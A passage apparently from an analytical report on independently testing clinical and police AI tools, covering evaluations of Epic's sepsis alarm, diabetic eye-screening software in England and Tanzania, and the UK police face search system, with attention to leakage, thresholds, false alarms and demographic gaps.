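Michigan Medicine's own threshold was 6. At that score or above, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Subtraction gives the other counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
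|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts (12%) were right, so staff who assessed each patient once would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they went back every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would assess 109 patients for each case they found.

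An alarm is most useful for patients whom doctors are slow to treat. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics within three hours of its onset. The Michigan paper described them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. About 60% of the 1,709 patients the alarm missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Together with the 183, that makes about 870 patients whom doctors did not treat in time. The alarm flagged 21% of them, compared with 33% of all sepsis cases.

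### Epic's reply

Epic had defined sepsis differently. It counted patients whose hospitals had billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected to both choices. Billing codes don't reliably show who had sepsis, because hospitals and departments bill differently. A model trained on the cases doctors recognised, dated to when they recognised them, also learns little about the cases they missed.

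Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Michigan's definition also used diagnosis codes, but only when clinical signs supported them, which is closer to what a hospital wants from a warning system.

Epic also criticized the test itself, telling Fierce Healthcare that Michigan had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, which would give fewer false alarms. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports the further objections that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had ignored two published studies of it.

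The complaint about the threshold has some merit when applied to the number of false alarms. But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range, and a higher one could only have increased the 67% of cases that the alarm missed. It would also have left the AUC at 0.63. Calibration would not have changed the AUC either, because the AUC depends only on the order in which the scores rank patients, and rescaling the scores so that a 10 means a 10% risk keeps that order. New weights could have changed the AUC, but the first version of the model used fixed weights, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

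Other tests that used billing codes got better results than Michigan's. Bennett and colleagues found 0.73, and Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and others that found 0.83. These tests took place at different hospitals, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from the definition. A second study at Michigan came closer to an answer by keeping the definition of sepsis fixed and changing only which scores counted.

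### Scores from before doctors acted

Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient formally meets the criteria for it. This can make an alarm look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:15 pm and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at 2:30 the patient's score passes the alarm's threshold. At 3:10 a blood result shows that an organ is failing, and the patient now meets the definition. An evaluator who counts every score before 3:10 will credit the alarm with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor had already ordered treatment when it went off.

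Researchers call it *label leakage* when a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. The first version of the Epic model was vulnerable to it because its inputs included antibiotics.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 adult stays at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The team treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The team then recalculated the results several times, discarding more of the later scores each time:

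| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for fluids | 0.61 | | 8% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | | |
| Also before any blood culture order | 0.53 | | 6% |
| Also before any lactate or blood culture order | 0.49 | | |
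| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the model's alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, picking patients at random would have done as well.

The first two rows both use Michigan's definition of who had sepsis, but the AUC is 0.87 if late scores count and 0.62 if they don't. The choice of time window alone can therefore change the AUC by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

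Besides leakage, the fall could be due to the record containing less information early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when the first of the four orders came, and 79 when they met the criteria. To check for this, Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar numbers of orders. The model still did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. They also built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, so it could not pick up on a doctor's orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

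The simple model lost nine points and Epic's lost fifteen, which suggests that much of Epic's drop came from the difficulty of early prediction and the rest from leakage. The simple model's score of 0.51 was also close to chance, so predicting sepsis before doctors diagnosed it may have been very hard at this hospital, whatever the inputs.

Five years earlier, Bennett and colleagues had reported a sign of the problem in Colorado. The score reached their threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. The model was not running in emergency departments at the time, which may explain part of the delay.

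A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), examined 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments in Houston, where doctors saw alerts from the model's first version as they worked. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, but this excludes 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts came outside that window. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to about 10%.

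### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. The company had begun work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version replaces fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can train it on their own records.

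Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, which it said had not existed when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 requires a rise in a score for organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Evaluators usually infer the suspicion from a body fluid culture and a course of antibiotics, so doctors' actions still affect the results, now through the reference standard. If no doctor suspected that a patient had an infection, the patient cannot count as a case, and the alarm is not penalised for missing that patient.

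*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which Wong also led, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits. At the four health systems, the second version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, while the first had 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Counting only scores from before doctors ordered cultures, lactate tests or antibiotics lowered the second version's AUCs only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

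The design may have favoured the new version, because staff saw its alerts while the old version ran unseen in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards classifying the patient as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3. The authors raised this possibility but found that sepsis rates had stayed similar to earlier ones, so the effect was probably small.

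Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, for almost six months in 2024. They had trained it on about 250,000 of the hospital group's earlier visits and tested it on 198,494 new ones. This time the results supported the vendor's figures, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with the 0.84 to 0.88 Epic had reported for this version.

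The results still depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. But at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, alerts were right most often under Sepsis-3, 11.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% under the Medicare definition, which identified fewer than half as many cases.

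Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's analysis, counting only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis, and concluded that performance did not drop significantly. That was true when the cut-off was blood cultures or antibiotics, but when it was the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of how often alerts are right also rose, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed, so the two AUCs may not be comparable. The second version seems to depend much less on doctors' orders than the first did, but the lactate result leaves some doubt.

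False alarms remain the larger problem. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. At Mass General Brigham, no more than half of the alerts were correct at any threshold.

Counting patients instead of alerts can hide this burden. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. When the team used only the highest score from each stay, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true one rose to 24. Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. Simulating an eight-hour mute lowered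 the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

Other teams that scored individual predictions got higher figures, between 0.75 and 0.86, for windows of four to 12 hours. They used locally trained models, which may explain part of the difference. The Tufts team also averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay, so it never compared a patient who had just arrived with one who had been in hospital for days.

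As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the sepsis alarm, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Why hospitals got different results

A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022 examined why the accuracy of the model's first version varied so much. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, since a hospital that treats many cancer patients will tend to have more sepsis and more patients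 with several illnesses too.

The second version's results fit the same explanation. Its two lowest AUCs in the four-system study, 0.82 and 0.85, came from large referral hospitals, which take the most complicated patients. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Easy cases raised that hospital group's overall AUC. In 68% of the visits tested, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer who wants the alarm for its wards.

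Hospitals cannot safely copy one another's thresholds either. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases studied, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores for such patients. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alarm caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. Doctors had already begun to act on most of the excluded cases, so an alert might have added little.

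### What a customer can and cannot test

A hospital that licenses the alarm needs no special access to test it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* explains that the software calculates and stores scores during normal operation, so Kamran's team only had to extract them and compare them with the patients' records. The hospital's ethics board approved the study without requiring patients' consent. The software also calculated the scores from the data available at the time, so they reflected any late or missing blood results, which a cleaned-up research data set might not reproduce.

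A hospital can also test an alarm before relying on it. NewYork-Presbyterian obtained Epic scores for 85,160 past encounters at eight hospitals while it considered switching from a simpler set of rules. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows from those data that an alarm with a higher AUC can do less good than one with a lower AUC when staff have time to answer only some alerts. Silent running, as at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, gives a hospital current data without exposing patients to an untested alarm. Hospitals that already depend on an alarm may not have that option. The four health systems in Wong's second study could not run both versions silently because they needed one for patient care.

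*The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), the editorial published with the 2021 paper, warned that more complex models might put "insurmountable barriers" in the way of local testing. The second version is much harder to read than a list of weights, but hospitals could still test it by comparing its scores with what happened to their patients. The editorial was more accurate in saying that health systems must pay for data scientists who can do this work. Most of the published tests come from large university systems, and a small hospital may have nobody to run one.

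There are limits to what a hospital can learn by running a licensed product. Epic has not named the three health systems whose data it used to develop the first version, so a customer cannot check how closely their patients resembled its own. It is also awkward to experiment with the inputs in a live records system. The most direct test for leakage would be to delete the antibiotics from each record and recalculate the score. This should be possible for the first version, since Epic says its customers' administrators can see the full formula and inputs, but Kamran and colleagues cut the records off by time instead.

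Stored scores also can't show whether the alarm saves lives. Epic answered the 2021 paper partly by citing a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the alarm to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues explain why such evidence can mislead. The study by Cull and others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alarm and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis, but it identified the patients by billing code. For example, if 20 of 100 coded patients die before the change, the death rate is 20%. If staff then become more alert to sepsis and also code 30 milder cases, the same 20 deaths among 130 patients give a rate of 15%, although nobody has been saved. A trial that turned the alarm on in randomly chosen wards would avoid this problem.

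It is unclear whether Epic's contracts limited what customers could publish. The Michigan researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" behind products like this one. Epic replied that its accuracy figures were on a website open to customers, but this does not help outside researchers or hospitals still choosing a vendor. The Michigan team did publish Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 next to its own result, and hospitals in Texas and Massachusetts have since published unflattering findings. They do not mention needing Epic's permission in their papers. Any such limits did not stop these hospitals, but could have discouraged others from publishing.

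## Eye-screening software run on national screening images

A hospital that tests its own sepsis alarm evaluates one product, usually one it has already bought. A health service that has not yet chosen a product needs to compare several on the same patients, without holding a licence for any of them. Researchers in London made this kind of comparison for software that reads photographs of the eye. Eight vendors supplied their programs, which the researchers ran on a server inside an NHS hospital trust.

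### What the software would replace

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, but treatment works best early, before the patient notices anything wrong. The UK therefore invites people with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their eyes photographed every one or two years. In England, trained staff called graders sort the photographs by severity:

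| Grade | Meaning | Referable? |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No visible retinopathy | No |
| R1 | Mild retinopathy | Only with M1 |
| R2 | Moderate to severe retinopathy | Yes |
| R3 | Proliferative retinopathy: fragile new vessels grow, which can bleed or detach the retina | Yes |
| M1 | Damage to the macula, the centre of the retina, recorded alongside the R grade | Yes |

Patients with referable disease go to a hospital or have their eyes photographed more often. The others return to routine screening.

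A primary grader looks at every patient's photographs. A secondary grader checks those with signs of disease and a random 10% of those without, and a third grader settles disagreements. Moorfields Eye Hospital, one of the institutions behind the London study, says in its announcement *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* that England's service produces around 18 million images a year and that a trained human can take up to 20 minutes per patient.

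In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, received a proposal to replace the primary grader with software. Secondary graders would see only the patients the software flagged, those whose photographs it could not read, and a random 10% of the rest. The committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of the evidence, explains that Scotland already uses a program called iGradingM to pick out the photographs that humans need to grade.

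### How the software reached the images

The main results are in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025). *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same team got access to the software.

The researchers first had to find the vendors, because no open database lists eye-screening software with a CE mark, the European certificate for medical devices. They identified 54 candidates, ruled out 32 that had no certificate, and invited the other 22 in May 2022. Three more vendors came forward later, bringing the total to 25. The team sent all vendors the same invitations and shared the answers to their questions anonymously, to treat them alike.

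Each vendor that joined signed an agreement to use a set of sample images only for testing its software and to delete them afterwards. The set held 6,268 images from 1,000 past screening visits, including poor-quality photographs and some that did not show a retina. The images came without human grades, so vendors could check that their software worked on NHS images but could not tune it to agree with NHS graders. None of the patients in the set appeared in the main test.

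Each vendor then packed its software into a container, a bundle with everything a program needs to run on someone else's machine. The researchers ran it on the sample images and compared the outputs with those the vendor had obtained on its own computers. If the outputs differed, the vendor sent a corrected version. Once a vendor had confirmed that its software was running properly, it could not easily have blamed a bad result on the installation.

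The main test took place in a *trusted research environment*, a secured computer system where approved people or programs process sensitive data that cannot leave it. Homerton Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust, which runs the North East London screening programme, hosted the system. Trust staff removed personal details from the images and gave each visit a code. They stored the human grades and the patients' age, sex and ethnicity separately under the same codes. The software produced a result for each visit, and statisticians at St George's, University of London, used the codes to match the results to the grades.

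Vendors could not enter the environment, and their software never had access to the grades. The researchers needed only the outputs, so vendors did not have to explain how their products worked. Vendors could also ask the researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement.

One of the vendors, NEC, also supplies the database in which the screening programme keeps its images and grades. Fajtl and colleagues state that nobody had used images from this centre to develop any of the systems. That assurance matters most for NEC, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

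Getting from invitation to a verified installation took 96 to 460 days, partly because several vendors had built their software for the cloud and struggled to make it run offline. The fastest program processed all the images in 13.5 hours. The slowest would have needed 105 days, which the team cut to 15 by running several copies at once. The results came out in late 2025, more than three years after the first invitations, and vendors update such products regularly. Fajtl and colleagues think a cloud-hosted research environment would have avoided many of the delays and made repeat tests easier.

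### Why the test needed 200,000 visits

The team used every visit to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022 that produced images, a total of 202,886 visits by 126,365 people, with 1.2 million images. About 32% of the visits were by White patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients.

The team chose the sample size so that it could measure sensitivity for R3, the rarest and most serious grade, about equally precisely in all three ethnic groups. Otherwise a system might appear to work equally well for Black patients only because the test had too few of them to reveal a difference. R3 appears in only 0.5% to 1% of visits. The team expected 100,000 visits to give 200 to 300 cases each among White and South Asian patients, but only 100 to 150 among Black patients. With 200,000 visits, it expected about 600 cases each among White and South Asian patients and 300 among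 Black patients.

Fajtl and colleagues calculated how low the true sensitivity could plausibly be (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval) for different numbers of cases:

| Measured sensitivity | 600 cases | 300 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 82.4% |
| 94% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 87.4% |
| 98% | 96.5% | 95.7% | 93.0% |

At a sensitivity of 90%, the lower confidence limit for a group with 100 cases is 3.6 points below that for a group with 300. The difference between 300 and 600 cases is only 1.3 points, or 0.8 at a sensitivity of 98%. The team had decided beforehand to accept a difference of about one point. It ended up with 700 cases among White patients, 710 among South Asian patients and 397 among Black patients, more than it had planned for.

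A system's performance can differ between groups even when it is measured equally precisely in each. For example, it could catch 99% of cases in one group and 93% in another, and the large sample makes such a gap visible.

Some subgroups were still small. For patients under 30 with R3, even the interval for the human primary graders ran from 93% to 100%. Many people also attended more than once in the two years, and the intervals are probably a little too narrow because they treat each visit as a separate case.

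### Results for each vendor

The reference standard was the final human grade for the patient's worse eye, after up to three graders had looked at it. The last column of the table gives the share of all visits that the software would pass to a human:

| System | Referable disease caught | R1 with M1 caught | R3 caught | False positives, no visible disease | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
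| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 94.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 87.3% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 83.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 79.9% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

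All eight systems caught at least 95.8% of visits graded R3. They were weakest on R1 with M1, mild retinopathy with damage to the macula. This grade made up 76% of the referable cases, so the overall sensitivity mostly reflects it. MONA, for example, missed about 3,700 of the 18,620 visits with this grade, but about 63 of the 1,978 with R3.

Most of these misses would probably have done little immediate harm. Rudnicka and colleagues checked what had happened to the referable patients with good eyesight whom the software missed. Depending on the system, 5 to 24 of them had needed urgent referral to an eye specialist, and another 6 to 56 had gone to a hospital eye department less urgently. Most of the others only had new photographs taken after one, three or six months. Human graders also disagree most about the milder grades, so some of the misses may be errors in the reference standard.

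Also sending everyone with poor eyesight to a human would raise the lowest sensitivity of any system from 83.7% to 87%. The paper describes the extra work as slight, but the smallest share of visits flagged by any system would rise from 23% to 35%.

Some differences between vendors reflect the choice of threshold. NEC's software flags almost everything, so it misses very little. But EyeArt caught more referable disease than EyeCheckup or DRISTi with fewer false positives, so it must be better at distinguishing patients with referable disease from those without it. The scoring also counted a technical failure as a flag, because a human would then have to look at the photographs. This is sensible for patients' safety, but it means software can gain sensitivity by failing often.

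Which systems pass depends on the standard. Human graders in England must catch more than 85% of referable disease and correctly clear more than 80% of people without it. Only Remidio met both targets, with 87.0% and 80.9%. The external review for the UK National Screening Committee concluded that three other systems, NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup, matched human graders in catching referable disease, though they wrongly flagged between 40% and 70% of people who had none. If the software only decides whose photographs a human will look at, a false alarm adds some grading time but does not send anyone to hospital, so the review's emphasis on sensitivity makes sense.

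The false alarms would still add to the secondary graders' work. By a rough count from the published grades, secondary graders now see about 41% of visits. They would see about 76% if NEC's software replaced the primary graders, 54% with EyeArt, and 31% with MONA. According to the review, little is known about how secondary graders would respond to the extra cases. It suggests also trying the software as a filter in front of the primary graders.

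Comparing the software with primary graders is slightly biased against the software. Ninety percent of the photographs that a primary grader marks as free of disease get no second check, so the primary grade becomes the final one. If the grader missed disease in one of them, the reference standard contains the same error, and software that detects the disease is scored as giving a false positive.

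Moorfields' announcement used the phrase "proven safe for NHS", but the evidence review was more cautious. It found enough evidence to try some of the systems in working clinics, but no prospective study in which software replaced the primary grader in a pathway like England's, and no recent British study of whether it would save money. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading, and it opened a consultation that ran until August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

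### Differences between groups of patients

For R2 and R3, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups of patients, though the gap reached seven points for older people. For R1 with M1, sensitivity usually varied by less than five points, but by up to 16 between age groups.

Some products had larger ethnic gaps than these averages show. DRISTi caught 91.0% of referable disease in White patients, 86.4% in South Asian patients and 83.9% in Black patients. Retmarker caught 87.6%, 82.8% and 80.3%. EyeArt had almost no gap, with 97.8%, 98.3% and 98.5%. Part of the difference comes from the mix of grades, because R1 with M1 made up 78% of referable disease in Black patients and 70% in White patients. But that would explain only about one of the seven percentage points between DRISTi's results for Black and White patients.

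MONA also caught less of the referable disease in older patients, 76.2% in those aged 75 or over compared with 90.2% in those under 30. Cataracts and small pupils spoil photographs of older eyes, and human graders have the same difficulty. Over eight years at two London screening centres, primary graders recognised 99.4% of active R3 as referable in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest.

False positive rates varied most. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt wrongly flagged 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of White patients, while DRISTi wrongly flagged 37.8% of Black patients and 54.4% of White patients. Both systems had more false positives among the oldest patients, and the White patients were older on average. Age could therefore explain some of DRISTi's gap, but it would have narrowed EyeArt's.

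Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the systems performed equitably on medium-risk and high-risk disease, and their figures support this. Moorfields Eye Hospital went further and said of the false alarms that the algorithms performed "consistently well across different ethnicity groups", which is hard to reconcile with gaps of 12 and 17 points.

### Four systems in Tanzania

A smaller study, published by Cleland and others in August 2026, tested four systems on 2,068 photographs of 689 patients from a regional screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Of these patients, 379 had referable disease. Graders from the English screening programme set the reference standard. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) summarises the results.

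The systems with higher sensitivity had lower specificity. Remidio had the highest sensitivity (93.7%) and the lowest specificity (70.3%), while OphtAI had the lowest sensitivity (83.9%) and the highest specificity (79.0%). SELENA+ (91.8% and 72.9%) and MONA (89.5% and 76.8%) were in between. A programme with few eye doctors might prefer a system that refers fewer healthy people, even if it misses more disease.

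When the researchers left out images that the human graders had found ungradeable, sensitivity rose to between 91.2% and 96.6%. The main figures from England already exclude visits with ungradeable images. Counting those visits as cases, because the patients also need another examination, lowers MONA's sensitivity in England from 84.2% to 75.2% and EyeArt's from 98.2% to 97.8%. A buyer comparing two published sensitivities therefore needs to know how ungradeable images were counted in each test.

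Three of the systems took part in both studies. Here the English figures include the ungradeable visits, which makes them more comparable with the Tanzanian ones:

| System | Sensitivity, England | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, England | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

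OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three in London and the least sensitive in Kilimanjaro. A quarter of the Tanzanian patients with referable disease had the severe, proliferative form, compared with 8% in London. Severe disease is easier to detect, which could explain why Remidio and MONA were more sensitive in Kilimanjaro than in London, but not why OphtAI hardly improved. The cameras, software versions or thresholds may also have differed. A ranking from one country is therefore a poor guide to the ranking in another.

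The Tanzanian study was too small to identify the best system and did not attempt to. With 379 cases, a sensitivity of about 90% is uncertain by three percentage points either way, so the results for Remidio and SELENA+ are too close to show which is more sensitive. Three systems caught all 93 cases of proliferative disease, and SELENA+ missed one. By the rule of three, a system that caught all 93 could still miss about 3% of such cases.

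Neither study could show whether patients benefit. A randomised trial across 24 Tanzanian hospitals came closer to showing this, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Among patients with referable disease, 35.9% of those screened with AI support went to a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those screened the usual way. No measure of accuracy would have predicted that difference, which could matter more to patients than a few percentage points of sensitivity.

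### The vendors that stayed out

Of the 25 vendors invited to take part in the English test, 18 expressed interest but only eight took part. Some withdrew, saying they were not confident their software would do well on the London images, that they could not deliver it within six months, or that it did not produce results specific to diabetic retinopathy. Another could not run its software offline, and others stopped replying.

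In Tanzania, the researchers identified 26 systems and tested four. Some of the other 22 did not meet the study's criteria, and several developers declined or did not respond. There can also be real practical obstacles in Tanzania. When the same centre chose software for Tanzanian hospitals, it needed a system that worked without the internet and kept patients' data in the country, as the International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* explains. It chose SELENA+.

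The absence of 17 of the 25 vendors limits what the results show about eye-screening software in general, but it does not affect the figures for the systems that took part, such as EyeArt's 98.2%. The sensitivity range of 83.7% to 98.7% covers only eight products, whose makers were willing to see their results published by name, and the other 17 may well include worse ones. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some vendors may have feared poor results, and that those who joined may have developed their software on similar patients.

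In an earlier American test, the lowest sensitivity was much lower. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, worse than the vendors' own tests had suggested. At the vendors' request, the researchers did not reveal which result belonged to which company. Perhaps companies with weak products will enter only if they can stay anonymous. But the American images dated from 2006 to 2018 and the software was older, so comparing the two tests cannot show whether anonymity explains the difference.

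Staying out of one test doesn't prove that a product is bad. SELENA+ missed the English test but took part in the Tanzanian one. In *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Drinkwater, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with Google's ARDA and Thirona's RetCAD in remote Australia. ARDA and RetCAD were also missing from the London results.

In a comment published with the English study, *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) argue that such studies should name vendors, even though this may put some off taking part. They compare the anonymous American results to a cancer trial that finds a life-prolonging drug but withholds its name. They would admit only companies that agree to be named in the results, and would publish the list of everyone invited,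 as the London team did.

They also acknowledge "the commercial risk to companies who already have data that supports their claim". Such a company can already sell its product on its own figures, and an independent test might contradict those figures. They say vendors would gain greater credibility and a chance to learn where their software needs work, but these benefits may not outweigh the risk for a vendor whose own figures are flattering. People who ran the English and Tanzanian studies helped write the comment, so they have a stake in this kind of testing.

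A large buyer can give vendors a reason to take part in independent testing even when no law requires it. The comment points out that a contract with a national screening programme is worth a lot of money to any company, and urges such programmes to use that leverage to get the best independent evidence. If they did, a vendor that can sell to individual clinics on the basis of its own brochure would have to take a test that identifies it by name to win the largest customer.

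## Police face search tested by a national laboratory

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software that police already used to search for faces in a national database. The laboratory is the UK's measurement institute and had no part in building the software. But the Home Office had bought the software, and it controlled when the results came out.

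### How a face search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, photographs of people detained at police stations. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the software scores its similarity to the custody images and lists the closest ones. This is *one-to-many* search, whereas a phone that checks its owner's face makes a *one-to-one* comparison. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator looks at the results and passes any likely match to an investigator, who must find other evidence before acting on it.

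Without a threshold to remove low scores, the software returns someone every time, even if the police have never arrested the suspect. Here sensitivity covers only searches for people who are in the database, and the false positive rate is the share of searches for people who are not in it that return anyone. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that a system normally applies one threshold to everyone, because it cannot adjust to whoever is in the photograph. If the software gives strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another, the same threshold will produce more false matches in the first group.

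### The test of the police software

The police database uses the face search program Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Staff had photographed them in 2022 in the style of custody images, on a police phone and with ordinary cameras, and the volunteers had also taken selfies. The laboratory mixed one custody-style picture of each volunteer into a gallery of about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 images for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

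The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 in which it left the volunteer's picture out, so any match in the second set was wrong. Because it knew who was in every test photograph, it had a much more reliable reference standard than a hospital has for sepsis.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The laboratory also reported results at five thresholds. All columns after the second are false positive rates:

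| Threshold | Sensitivity | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

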